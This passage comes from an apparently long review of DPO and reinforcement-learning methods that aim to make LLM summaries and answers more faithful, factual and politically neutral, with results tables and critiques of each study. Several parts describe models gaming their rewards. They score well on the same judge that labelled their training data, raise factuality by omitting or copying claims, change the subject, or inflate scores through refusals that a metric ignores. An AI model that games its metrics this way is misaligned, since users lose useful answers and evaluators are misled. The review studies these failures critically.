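They also replaced the prompted judge with the word-matching metric ROUGE. Both reranking and DPO did worse with it, even though ROUGE had beaten the prompted judge on faithfulness pairs in the judge tests. The likely reason is that they averaged ROUGE's recall and precision into one score. In the tests, recall did well on coverage but picked the more faithful summary only 39% of the time, while precision did well on faithfulness but picked the summary with better coverage only 44% of the time. Averaging the two would cancel much of what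 each does well. The result is therefore evidence against that particular mixture, and weaker evidence against word overlap in general.

### The quality of the feedback

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, varied the judge while keeping the training method fixed. Their models are now old, but the study remains useful because it compares several kinds of feedback under the same conditions and includes human ratings.

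They collected 14,000 documents from seven datasets, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings, and had 13 models summarise them. A judge then scored the summaries in one of four ways:

1. Llama-3-8B, a small model, gave each summary one overall score from 1 to 5.
2. Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, did the same.
3. The larger model gave separate scores for faithfulness, completeness (the share of key facts included) and conciseness (the share of sentences that convey a key fact).
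4. The larger model checked the summary sentence by sentence for faithfulness and fact by fact for the other two, which gave percentages.

A summary could be the chosen text in a pair if it scored at least 4, or 80%. The rejected text had to score at least one point, or 20 percentage points, lower. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on 92,000 such pairs from each type of feedback, and human annotators rated 70 summaries from each model:

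| Feedback used for DPO | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| Small judge, overall score | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 |
| Large judge, overall score | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 |
| Large judge, three scores | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 |
| Large judge, detailed checks | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 |

With the small judge, completeness rose while faithfulness fell. Better coverage therefore doesn't always come with better faithfulness, although it seems to have done so for the political summaries. When Song and colleagues ranked pairs only by completeness in an experiment with automatic scoring, faithfulness also fell, from 0.864 to 0.846. The one-sentence limit in the political experiment may have helped by leaving the model less room to pad.

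The detailed checks worked best, perhaps because of which texts they rejected. With overall scores, the large judge gave nearly every summary from a modern language model at least a 4. Most of the rejected texts, 74% with one score and 81% with three, came from three older systems. Those pairs mainly taught the model to write like a modern language model, which it already did. With detailed checks, 69% of the rejected texts came from modern models, so the pairs contained the kinds of error the model itself was likely to make.

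The scores from the judge with three separate scores correlated more closely with human ratings than those from the single-score judge (0.589 against 0.470), but using it led to a less faithful model. The difference in faithfulness (0.925 against 0.947) may be noise, since each model was tested on only 70 summaries. Still, it is consistent with the judge tests, where a higher correlation didn't guarantee better choices.

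The automatic scores in this study warrant more caution than the human ratings because the evaluator used the same sentence-by-sentence method and, it appears, the same large model as the best feedback. The DPO model had therefore been trained to produce summaries that this kind of evaluator scores highly. However, the methods ranked in much the same order in the human ratings, and the trends also held with GPT-4o as the evaluator.

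Song and colleagues found that training on 13,000 preference pairs raised automatically scored faithfulness from 0.864 to 0.914. Training on 23,000 pairs raised it to 0.937, and adding more pairs brought no further improvement. With the same feedback, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single texts labelled good or bad instead of from comparisons between two, lowered faithfulness to 0.809 but raised conciseness from 0.450 to 0.788.

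Later work has tried other ways to build the pairs. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) labels them by combining several factual-consistency metrics, which should help to the extent that the metrics make different mistakes. *TrueBrief* (2026) investigates whether DPO benefits from several rejected summaries for each chosen one. In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), GPT-4.1 compares two sampled summaries of a recording, and pairs without a clear preference are dropped. In an earlier training stage, the model had learned to write repetitive or invented text that its teacher model scored highly. The paper used DPO to correct this and reports fewer hallucinations afterwards.

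### Pairs that need no judge

A developer can avoid the judge's errors by generating one text with a method likely to make it faithful and the other with a method likely to make it unfaithful, then labelling each text by its method.

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, used two decoding methods to build preference pairs. The chosen summary comes from beam search, which keeps the six most probable partial summaries at each step and returns the most probable finished one. The rejected summary comes from random sampling, which earlier work had found less faithful because a random draw can lead to claims that the source doesn't support. Their method, MPO, then runs ordinary DPO on one pair per document.

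They tested it on Reddit posts and BBC articles, using three models of six or seven billion parameters that had already been trained on human-written summaries. The table gives AlignScore (0 to 100) before and after MPO, for both greedy decoding and beam search.

| Data and model | Greedy, before | Greedy, after | Beam, before | Beam, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit, GPT-J | 83.5 | 86.8 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
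| Reddit, Mistral | 82.7 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 92.1 |
| Reddit, Llama 2 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 84.9 | 85.3 |
| BBC, GPT-J | 52.7 | 54.4 | 64.0 | 65.3 |
| BBC, Mistral | 60.0 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| BBC, Llama 2 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 65.8 | 67.3 |

Every score rose, though some by less than half a point. In five of the six rows, the original model with beam search did better than the trained model with greedy decoding. Training therefore provided only part of the benefit of beam search, and a developer who can run beam search on every request would gain more from doing so than from MPO alone.

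Choi and colleagues asked annotators to compare MPO with a DPO model trained on human preferences. They picked 50 cases in which AlignScore clearly favoured MPO and 50 in which it favoured the other model. The annotators preferred MPO in 51 of the 100 cases, but that figure depends on the selection and doesn't show that the models are equally good. Their agreement with AlignScore in 69 of the cases is more informative. When GPT-3.5 compared the two models on a much larger sample, MPO won 47% of the time with beam search and 50% with greedy decoding.

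The two texts in a pair must also differ enough. When greedy summaries replaced random ones as the rejected texts, GPT-J's AlignScore fell from 89.2 to 52.0, and its summaries shared almost no wording with the human-written ones. Beam search and greedy decoding often produce nearly the same text, and very similar pairs also caused the worst likelihood displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Swapping the original roles, so that random summaries became the chosen texts, lowered AlignScore only slightly, to 87.6.

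Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, create the unfaithful text deliberately. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on half of the training data, so that it learns the task.
2. For each source in the other half, generate a corrupted text one token at a time. With probability α, draw the next token from the original model, which sees the text so far but not the source. Otherwise, draw it from the fine-tuned model, which sees both.
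3. Pair the human-written reference, as the chosen text, with the corrupted one.
4. Train the fine-tuned model on these pairs with DPO.

Samples drawn without the source add whatever usually comes next in that kind of text. For a patient record that says only "antibiotics", such a sample might name amoxicillin, a common treatment for pneumonia that isn't in the record. The corrupted text remains fairly fluent, so the model can't rely on bad grammar and has to learn which version the source supports better.

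Training worked best when α, the amount of corruption, was between 0.4 and 0.6. If α is too low, the two texts are so alike that training lowers the probability of both, and the model starts to repeat itself. If α is too high, the corrupted text barely relates to the source, so the model easily tells the two texts apart and learns little.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, SCOPE raised Llama-2-7B's AlignScore from 80.7 to 83.7 on chat conversations, from 56.3 to 65.1 on BBC articles and from 46.9 to 58.2 on medical papers. GPT-4 also favoured SCOPE's summaries for faithfulness more often than not. On BBC articles, it chose SCOPE's summary in 61% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 36%. SCOPE's gains are larger than MPO's, but Duong and colleagues chose α by its AlignScore on held-out data, which favours SCOPE on that metric.

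The human evaluation of SCOPE covered one-sentence descriptions of tables, not summaries. Annotators found SCOPE's description more faithful in 40% of 125 cases and the fine-tuned model's in 15%, with the rest tied. GPT-4's judgements on the same kind of task were similar, at 35% and 18%, which is some reason to trust its judgements of summaries.

### Ranking by agreement

In *BRIDO*, Lee, Goka and Ko (2025) rank candidate summaries by how closely each resembles the others, as minimum Bayes risk decoding does, and train a model on the ranking. They argue that a fact has one correct version and many wrong ones, so invented details should be in the minority in a large, varied set of candidates.

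BRIDO generates 32 candidate summaries and scores each by its average ROUGE overlap with the others. A contrastive loss then trains the model to give higher-ranked candidates a higher probability per word, with a wider margin where the scores are further apart. This resembles DPO but uses no reference model, and an ordinary imitation loss on the human-written summary keeps the model from drifting.

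The method adapts an earlier one, BRIO, which ranked candidates by their overlap with the human-written summary. GPT-4 rated factual consistency on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | BBC articles | CNN and Daily Mail articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 3.62 | 4.42 |
| BRIO | 3.68 | 4.45 |
| BRIDO | 3.80 | 4.55 |
| BRIDO, tuned further | 3.91 | 4.62 |

The tuned version gives the human-written summary half the weight in the ranking, so it no longer relies on agreement alone. Lee and colleagues chose its settings based on GPT-4 scores and had no human ratings, so the results in the last row are probably somewhat optimistic.

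Word overlap is also a weak test of whether texts agree in meaning. Two summaries can differ by only one word even though one describes an article as praising the election police and the other describes it as attacking them. For political summaries, a measure that detects reversed claims would be safer.

The human-written summaries did worst on most of the metrics that Lee and colleagues tried, which helps to explain why preference training can succeed where imitation fails. These summaries are introductory sentences or highlights that journalists wrote to accompany the article, so they often contain facts that the article doesn't repeat. When Song and colleagues trained a model to imitate human-written summaries, its automatic faithfulness score fell from 0.864 to 0.774. SCOPE uses similar texts as its chosen examples and still improves faithfulness, presumably because the corrupted texts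 it uses as rejected examples contain far more unsupported material.

### Copying and omission

A model can make its summaries more faithful without understanding the source any better. It can copy sentences, which the source supports by definition, or leave out anything difficult. Copying can still misrepresent opinion writing, because an author often states an opposing view before attacking it, and a copied sentence may present that view as the author's own.

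Ri and colleagues measured copying in several ways. One is the share of four-word sequences in the summary that don't appear in the source. Another, extractive fragment density, is the sum of the squared lengths of all copied runs of words, divided by the length of the summary. Squaring makes long runs count for much more than short ones. In a 40-word summary, one copied run of ten words gives a density of 2.5, while five separate two-word runs give 0.5.

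| Method | New four-word sequences | Density of copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 93.0% | 1.82 |
| PINE | 84.8% | 3.34 |
| Reranking | 94.9% | 1.45 |
| DPO | 95.3% | 1.42 |

Reranking and DPO copied less from the source than zero-shot prompting, so copying can't explain their gains. PINE copied the most but was no more faithful, because it included fewer supported points as well as fewer unsupported ones. Omission doesn't explain the gains either, since the DPO summaries left out fewer key points than the zero-shot ones and were about 5% longer. Reranked summaries were about 9% shorter than the zero-shot ones but contained more supported points.

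Song and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates one good summary per document. Their abstractiveness score is higher when a summary uses more new wording, and all the figures come from automatic evaluation:

| Training | Faithfulness | Abstractiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.864 | 0.696 |
| DPO with detailed feedback | 0.931 | 0.691 |
| Imitating the best summary overall | 0.894 | 0.588 |
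| Imitating the most faithful summary | 0.903 | 0.559 |

Imitation improved faithfulness but also made the model copy more, while DPO improved it further with almost no change in copying. Song and colleagues think this is because imitation presents a single correct answer for each document, but preference pairs show the model several acceptable summaries. The DPO model also learned from rejected texts, so the two models weren't trained on the same information.

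DPO can still lead to copying if the chosen texts contain it. Choi and colleagues ran MPO for three rounds, each time using the latest model's beam-search summaries as the chosen texts. Beam search tends to stay close to the source's wording, so each round increased copying, and faithfulness rose with it. In one example, the third-round summary of a Reddit post was nearly the same as the post's title. Developers who train in rounds should therefore track copying as well as faithfulness.

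Copying also distorts some of the metrics. On a metric that generates questions from the summary and answers them from the source, the base model scored 80.6 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, BRIDO 75.5 and BRIO 65.9, although GPT-4 had ranked the base model last. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the base model's heavy copying, which such metrics reward. This is plausible, but without human ratings it is hard to rule out that BRIDO made more errors on those articles. SCOPE's summaries of BBC articles overlapped less with the human-written ones, with ROUGE-L falling from 34.9 to 27.6. Those references often contain unsupported facts, so the drop could mean fewer invented facts, more copying or both.

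Some of Song and colleagues' gains came from omission. When they ranked pairs only by faithfulness, completeness barely changed but conciseness rose from 0.450 to 0.686, meaning that a smaller proportion of the trained model's sentences conveyed no key fact. A model can make many mistakes in side details, so leaving them out would raise faithfulness without lowering a completeness score that counts only key facts. This improves the summary for most readers, but in a political summary an omitted detail may be the qualification that separates what an author argued from a cruder version of it.

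## Do they make answers more accurate when there is no source text?

Several DPO methods raise the share of correct claims in answers that a model writes from memory, at least in their designers' own tests. Some of that gain comes from making fewer claims. An independent attempt in 2026 to reproduce five related methods found almost no improvement over the untrained model.

### What the judge checks against

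Without an article to compare the text with, a judge needs some other reference.

One option is to check claims against an outside reference such as Wikipedia or a web search. This is the most independent check, but a true claim counts as unsupported if the search misses the evidence. Checking can also be slow. VeriScore, which checks each claim against web search results, took about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

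A second option is to use the model's own knowledge. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025) has a model rate the claims in its own answers and uses the ratings for DPO. This needs no search, but it can't catch a false claim that the model rates as true.

The third option is to favour answers that agree with the other samples, as in minimum Bayes risk decoding and BRIDO. This has the same weakness, because the samples can agree on a mistake that the model makes repeatedly.

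### Counting claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so most scoring systems split it into separate claims and check each one. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, set out the usual measures:

Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

Recall at K = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

K is the number of supported claims that a good answer should have. It stands in for a list of key points, which open questions don't have. F1 at K is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Here are four possible answers to a question about Canberra, with K = 4:

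| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia's capital, founded in 1913, on the coast, two million inhabitants | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Australia's capital, founded in 1913 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Australia's capital | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Australia's capital, plus three true facts about Sydney | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

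The second answer has twice the precision of the first but adds no information. The second and third answers differ in recall, but neither precision nor recall penalises the fourth for changing the subject.

### Ignoring misleading sentences

Ordinary DPO treats each answer as a unit. If a chosen answer has four true sentences and one false one, training rewards all five. Mask-DPO, from Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, avoids this:

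1. The model samples several answers to each question.
2. A trained judge called ANAH-v2 labels each sentence as correct or incorrect.
3. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen text, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected text.
4. The DPO loss counts only the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions. They tested it on 177 questions about other topics and 183 requests for biographies. They used both ANAH-v2 and FActScore, which splits answers into smaller claims.

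| Test | Correct, before → after | Incorrect, before → after | Score, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New topics, ANAH-v2 (all sentences) | 461 → 548 | 476 → 161 | 49.2% → 77.5% |
| New topics, FActScore (claims per answer) | 5.95 → 5.90 | 21.29 → 18.59 | 19.4% → 25.6% |
| Biographies, FActScore (claims per answer) | 16.83 → 12.16 | 31.57 → 15.24 | 30.3% → 39.4% |

The gain is by far the largest when measured with ANAH-v2, but ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, so the model may have learned to score well on ANAH-v2 in particular. According to FActScore, the trained model made no more correct claims than before on new topics, and 28% fewer in biographies. Its biographies scored higher because the number of incorrect claims halved. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B had a similar score of 40.5% but made almost twice as many correct claims per biography.

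Masking accounted for about a third of the improvement on new topics. Plain DPO on the same kind of pairs scored 68.4% with ANAH-v2 and 23.4% with FActScore.

Another experiment shows that training on good texts can make a model less accurate. Gu and colleagues let the model read a reference document while writing the chosen answers, but not the rejected ones. After training, its ANAH-v2 score was 39.4%, below the untrained model's. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between the two prompts. The trained model also wrote more than twice as many sentences as the untrained one, so it may have learned to include details it could only get right with the document.

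### Does training add accuracy beyond selection?

Gu and colleagues also compared best-of-n sampling before and after training, using ANAH-v2 to pick the most factual answer:

| Candidates | Untrained | Mask-DPO | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.8% | 70.7% | 22.9 |
| 16 | 73.4% | 89.8% | 16.4 |
| 64 | 76.9% | 92.8% | 15.9 |
| 256 | 81.0% | 94.1% | 13.1 |

The best of 16 answers from the untrained model scored slightly higher than a single answer from the trained model, but selecting it requires generating 16 answers and running a judge for each request. Combining selection with training worked better than either alone.

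Gu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that Mask-DPO changed the model's internal knowledge. Their evidence is that the scores before and after training differed even with 256 samples. In earlier work on mathematics, the two scores converged as the number of samples grew, which suggested that training had only made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

The evidence for this is weak. The difference shrank by more than 40%, but partly because scores can't exceed 100%. DPO can make an answer more likely than best-of-256 can, so a remaining difference is compatible with training that only shifts probabilities. The training questions covered different topics from the test questions, and the model itself wrote the training answers, so there was no obvious source of new facts about the test topics. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to leave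 out the kinds of claim it often gets wrong, which would fit the shorter biographies.

ANAH-v2 labelled the pairs, selected the best-of-n answers and scored the results, so any systematic error it made would raise all the best-of-n scores. A test that used a separate evaluator and also counted correct claims would be more informative.

### Correcting pairs that favour the false answer

Preference data can be wrong about facts because people like fluent, confident answers. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a confident answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital, which annotators may prefer to a plain "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, works as follows:

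1. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer in a pair as factual or hallucinated.
2. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, the developer swaps them.
3. If the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is not, the loss subtracts a margin λ from the gap between their log-ratios. All other pairs get the ordinary DPO loss.

The margin keeps the weight high on pairs that the model already orders correctly, which plain DPO gives less and less weight. With β = 0.1 and the recommended λ = 100, a pair's weight is still almost 1 at a gap of 20 nats and falls to 0.5 only at 100 nats. Keeping the weight this high could make likelihood displacement worse.

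Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, some with errors that a language model had inserted on purpose. GPT-4o-mini then scored answers to held-out questions from 0 to 10, and an answer below 5 counted as hallucinated:

| Model | Untrained | Plain DPO | F-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
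| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Plain DPO on general preferences made five of the seven models worse. F-DPO beat plain DPO on all seven models and the untrained model on six. Both parts of F-DPO, swapping and the margin, helped in most models. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping alone gave a rate of 3.6% and the margin alone gave 3.2%.

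These figures don't include claim counts, so they don't show whether the answers became shorter. But Chaduvula and colleagues describe the F-DPO model's answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as "more cautious, concise responses". On the multiple-choice version of that test, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. The rise is better evidence of a real change because the test has fixed answers, but it measures which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability, not what the model would write.

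GPT-4o-mini labelled the training pairs and also scored the results. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (0.8), but they don't reflect only factuality. In one example, it gave a refusal to help break an agency's encryption a factuality score of 9. It gave an answer that complied with the request a 1, because the answer promoted illegal acts. A model could therefore raise its score by refusing more often. The gains also mostly disappeared on AlpacaEval's general requests, where Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the held-out questions, rose from 1.7% hallucinated answers to 3.0%.

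### Rewarding claims that recur

Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization (ACPO) needs neither a stronger model nor an outside reference. It is unrelated to the method of the same name for images and text. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, describe these steps:

1. The model writes 30 answers to a question.
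2. A program splits them into sentences and treats each sentence as one claim.
3. A small language model groups sentences with similar meanings across all 30 answers.
4. Each sentence earns its answer +1 if its group contains at least two sentences, and −1 if it stands alone.
5. The answers with the highest and lowest totals form a pair for DPO.

An answer with two recurring claims and one isolated claim scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Building a pair took 3.3 seconds per question, compared with more than 15 minutes when GPT-4 verified the sentences.

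They trained two small models on 2,097 questions from LongFact, which asks for detailed factual answers, and tested them on other LongFact questions and on biographies. FActScore gave these results:

| Model and test | Precision, before → after | Claims per answer, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8% → 82.1% | 121.2 → 143.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9% → 58.0% | 61.0 → 68.0 |
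| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 78.0% → 84.6% | 90.2 → 70.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 41.7% → 51.8% | 88.4 → 67.1 |

Llama made more claims, and a slightly larger share of them were correct. Multiplying precision by the number of claims gives a rough count of correct claims, which rose from 97 to 118 on LongFact. Phi-3's precision improved more, but it made fewer claims. In its biographies, incorrect claims fell from about 52 to 32, while correct ones fell only from 37 to 35.

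The scoring rule explains why the two models moved in opposite directions. Phi-3's answers contained more isolated sentences than recurring ones, so an answer could score higher by having fewer sentences. Replacing some rejected answers with longer ones raised Phi-3's claim count on LongFact from 70.7 to 75.6 without reducing precision, still below the untrained model's 90.2.

These gains depend on which claims the model drops, not just on how short its answers are. When Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues always chose the shortest answer, Phi-3 made only 10.6 claims per biography, but its precision was 42.8%, about the same as before training.

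They also used the consistency score to select answers from the untrained Phi-3. This raised biography precision from 42.9% to 45.7% and kept nearly all the claims, whereas training raised it to 51.8% with a fifth fewer claims. Training therefore gave higher precision than selection, unlike in the Mask-DPO comparison with 16 samples, but selection gave a slightly larger number of correct claims. A second round of training made the model's answers more consistent but lowered precision to 48.2%.

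### The same reward with reinforcement learning and DPO

A knowledge-consistency method called KLCF rewards a model both for avoiding false claims and for including true ones that it already knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, prepare the reward in advance:

1. The untrained model writes eight answers to each question, and another model extracts the claims.
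2. A verifier checks the claims against Wikipedia.
3. The most important supported claims become a checklist for that question, with about 11 items on average.
4. The supported and refuted claims serve as training data for a small judge of truthfulness.

During training, an answer receives reward for covering the checklist, not contradicting it, and making claims that the small judge rates as true. No further searches are needed.

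Li, Wang and colleagues used this reward in two ways on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new groups of answers and learns from those that score above their group's average. For DPO, they trained the model on fixed pairs, each made of the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers. They also tried both methods with FActScore, which rewards only precision. The table shows results on LongFact. The counts of supported claims are lower bounds calculated from recall at 64, and GPT-4.1 judged the win rate against the original model.

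| Training | Precision | Supported claims, at least | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.760 | 26 | – |
| DPO, FActScore | 0.765 | 26 | 47.2% |
| DPO, KLCF reward | 0.779 | 28 | 56.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, FActScore | 0.780 | 26 | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, KLCF reward | 0.783 | 43 | 79.3% |

With the KLCF reward, DPO and reinforcement learning had almost the same precision, but reinforcement learning produced about 50% more supported claims. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning could reward longer answers as the model began to write them, while DPO trained only on the original samples. The comparison isn't exact, because the reinforcement-learning reward also included terms for style, format and length.

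The choice of reward mattered at least as much. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B only for truthfulness, its precision on LongWiki, a test based on Wikipedia articles, rose from 0.435 to 0.724. But its recall at 32 fell from 0.661 to 0.369, or from at least 21 supported claims per answer to at least 12. Rewarding only the checklist slightly raised recall and slightly lowered precision. Combining the two rewards raised precision to 0.552 and recall to 0.681.

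### Answers that miss the question

Rewarding a model for the number of true claims it makes can lead it to change the subject. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Their reward for reinforcement learning therefore has three terms:

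supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + λ × ln(1 + supported claims) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The extra 1 in the first denominator favours detail, so one correct claim out of one scores 0.50, while 50 out of 50 score 0.98. The second term also rewards detail, but by less for each further claim, and the third discourages irrelevant answers. On six test sets, they report an average gain of 23.1 percentage points in precision and 23% more correct claims, with no loss of helpfulness.

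More factual answers tend to be shorter, so ordinary preference pairs teach a model trained with DPO to write less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried a simpler remedy for this, keeping only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 10% and in precision by more than 10 percentage points. This removes length as a clue to which answer is preferred, but it does not address relevance.

### An independent reproduction

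Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five factuality methods, including the reward just described, but could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on biographies, general factual requests and two sets of short questions. No method significantly beat the original model, except in two cases on the long-answer tests.

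The failures often involved length or relevance. One method, designed for short questions, reduced long answers to a single word. A model released with another method declined most questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and its score rose partly because the metric left out refusals. With Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, 36% of biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. When Amatya and colleagues excluded irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

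The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues also has limits. In the original set-up for that reward, they ran only a tenth of the published training. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% while correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9, but these results are weak evidence of what full training would do. They didn't test Mask-DPO, F-DPO, ACPO or KLCF, though they did test FactAlign, which ACPO had beaten in three of four comparisons. FactAlign's released model improved on its base model, but the version they retrained did not, probably because they left out some general training data.

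The result for FLAME, which uses DPO on pairs ranked by precision, was more mixed. Its biographies scored higher than the original paper reported (54.2 against 47.9), but its win rate for helpfulness against ordinary DPO was 37.7%, compared with the 51.2% originally reported. Amatya and colleagues also found that changing the evidence source, the value of K or the judge affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

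## Do they reduce political and social bias?

DPO can make a model's summaries much more neutral when the user's prompt pushes for a political slant, but a carefully worded prompt worked about as well in that experiment. DPO can also improve answers to questions about gender stereotypes, but training against gender bias made some models worse on questions about other groups. Reinforcement learning has made one model treat left-wing and right-wing requests more alike, according to automatic judges.

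### Requests for a slanted summary

In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) had five models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, summarise transcripts of 100 videos of US Congress proceedings. The transcripts were about 1,150 words long, and the summaries were 100 words.

Each model received a neutral request and two slanted ones, a liberal version with phrases such as "systemic oppression" and a conservative version with phrases such as "traditional American values". A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then scored the summaries for political neutrality from 1 (extreme bias) to 5 (no bias), with no human raters.

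Panchagnula and colleagues tried two ways to reduce bias in responses to the slanted requests. They used a reasoning prompt with instructions to set aside the ideology in the request, identify the policy under debate, list the main arguments for and against it, and plan a neutral opening. They also tested DPO without those instructions.

| Model | Neutral request | Slanted request | Slanted, with reasoning prompt | Slanted, after DPO |
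| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.66 | 1.20 | 4.57 | 4.37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.60 | 1.66 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.64 | 2.46 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.85 | 1.56 | 3.20 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.47 | 1.70 | 4.86 | 3.08 |
| Average | 4.24 | 1.72 | 4.16 | 3.98 |

The paper's text gives 2.14 as the average for slanted requests without a remedy, but the five scores in its table average 1.72. By either figure, both remedies restored most of the lost neutrality.

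The reasoning prompt's small lead over DPO comes entirely from Qwen3.5-9B. Across the other four models, DPO averages 4.2 and the reasoning prompt 4.0. DPO also raised Phi-4-mini and Ministral above their scores for neutral requests. The prompt is much cheaper than DPO, so a developer would probably try it first.

Panchagnula and colleagues don't report how they made the preference pairs, which is a serious gap. If the judge that scored the summaries also chose the training texts, the models may have learned to produce what that judge scores as neutral. They also don't report whether they kept the test transcripts out of training. If they trained on those transcripts, the DPO scores may overstate how well the models would summarise new debates.

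Besides reducing neutrality, the slanted requests also lowered Llama-3-8B's score for factual alignment from 4.87 to about 1.9 and its score for coverage from 4.0 to about 2.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also became slanted, scoring 1.3 for neutrality on the liberal request and 2.0 on the conservative one. For DPO, the paper gives only neutrality scores. A vague summary that endorses nobody could score 5 for neutrality, so the trained models' summaries may be neutral without being accurate or complete.

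This experiment mainly measures whether a model goes along with a user who wants a slant. With neutral requests, the models already averaged 4.24, which left little for training to correct. The result is therefore weak evidence about bias that users didn't ask for, such as Ri and colleagues' summaries that left out half of one side's case.

Best-of-n would probably do worse than DPO on slanted requests, because nearly all the candidates would be slanted. If 2% of a model's summaries were neutral under such a request, a set of nine candidates would include a neutral one only 17% of the time. A developer could change the prompt before sampling so that more of the candidates are neutral.

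DPO did less well in a related task, in which a model combines several people's opinions into a statement of their consensus. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained a model on pairs of sound and distorted consensus statements. Together with other protective measures, this training made the statements modestly more robust to participants who tried to manipulate the result. A pipeline that included reinforcement learning helped far more, but it also taught the model to count who agreed and who disagreed before writing, so the gain may be due as much to the count as to the training method.

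### Treating opposing requests alike

A model can treat two sides differently even when each answer seems defensible alone. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It gave a long list of criticisms of Christianity, but declined to make what it called a blanket attack on Islam and offered narrower criticisms of laws and extremist movements. Phan and colleagues call this difference covert political bias.

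They measure it with 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Five prompt templates ask the model to praise or criticise each topic, which gives 1,000 requests. A judge then produces two scores:

- Sentiment Consistency compares the two answers in a pair. The judge looks for differences in framing, caveats, scepticism and so on, using a list of 38 techniques, and decides whether the pair shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
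- Helpfulness Consistency rates each answer separately as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful, and averages the ratings.

A model can do well on the first score but badly on the second by hedging every answer, or do the opposite by arguing enthusiastically for any position it is given.

The second score's name is misleading because it measures average helpfulness, so only a score near 100% guarantees equal treatment. If partial help counts as half, a model that fully helps the left and doesn't help the right at all would score 50%, the same as a model that partially helps both.

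Political Consistency Training uses reinforcement learning with two kinds of prompt, about 500 of each. One kind asks the model to explain how good or bad something is, and a judge rewards direct, substantive answers. The other works as follows:

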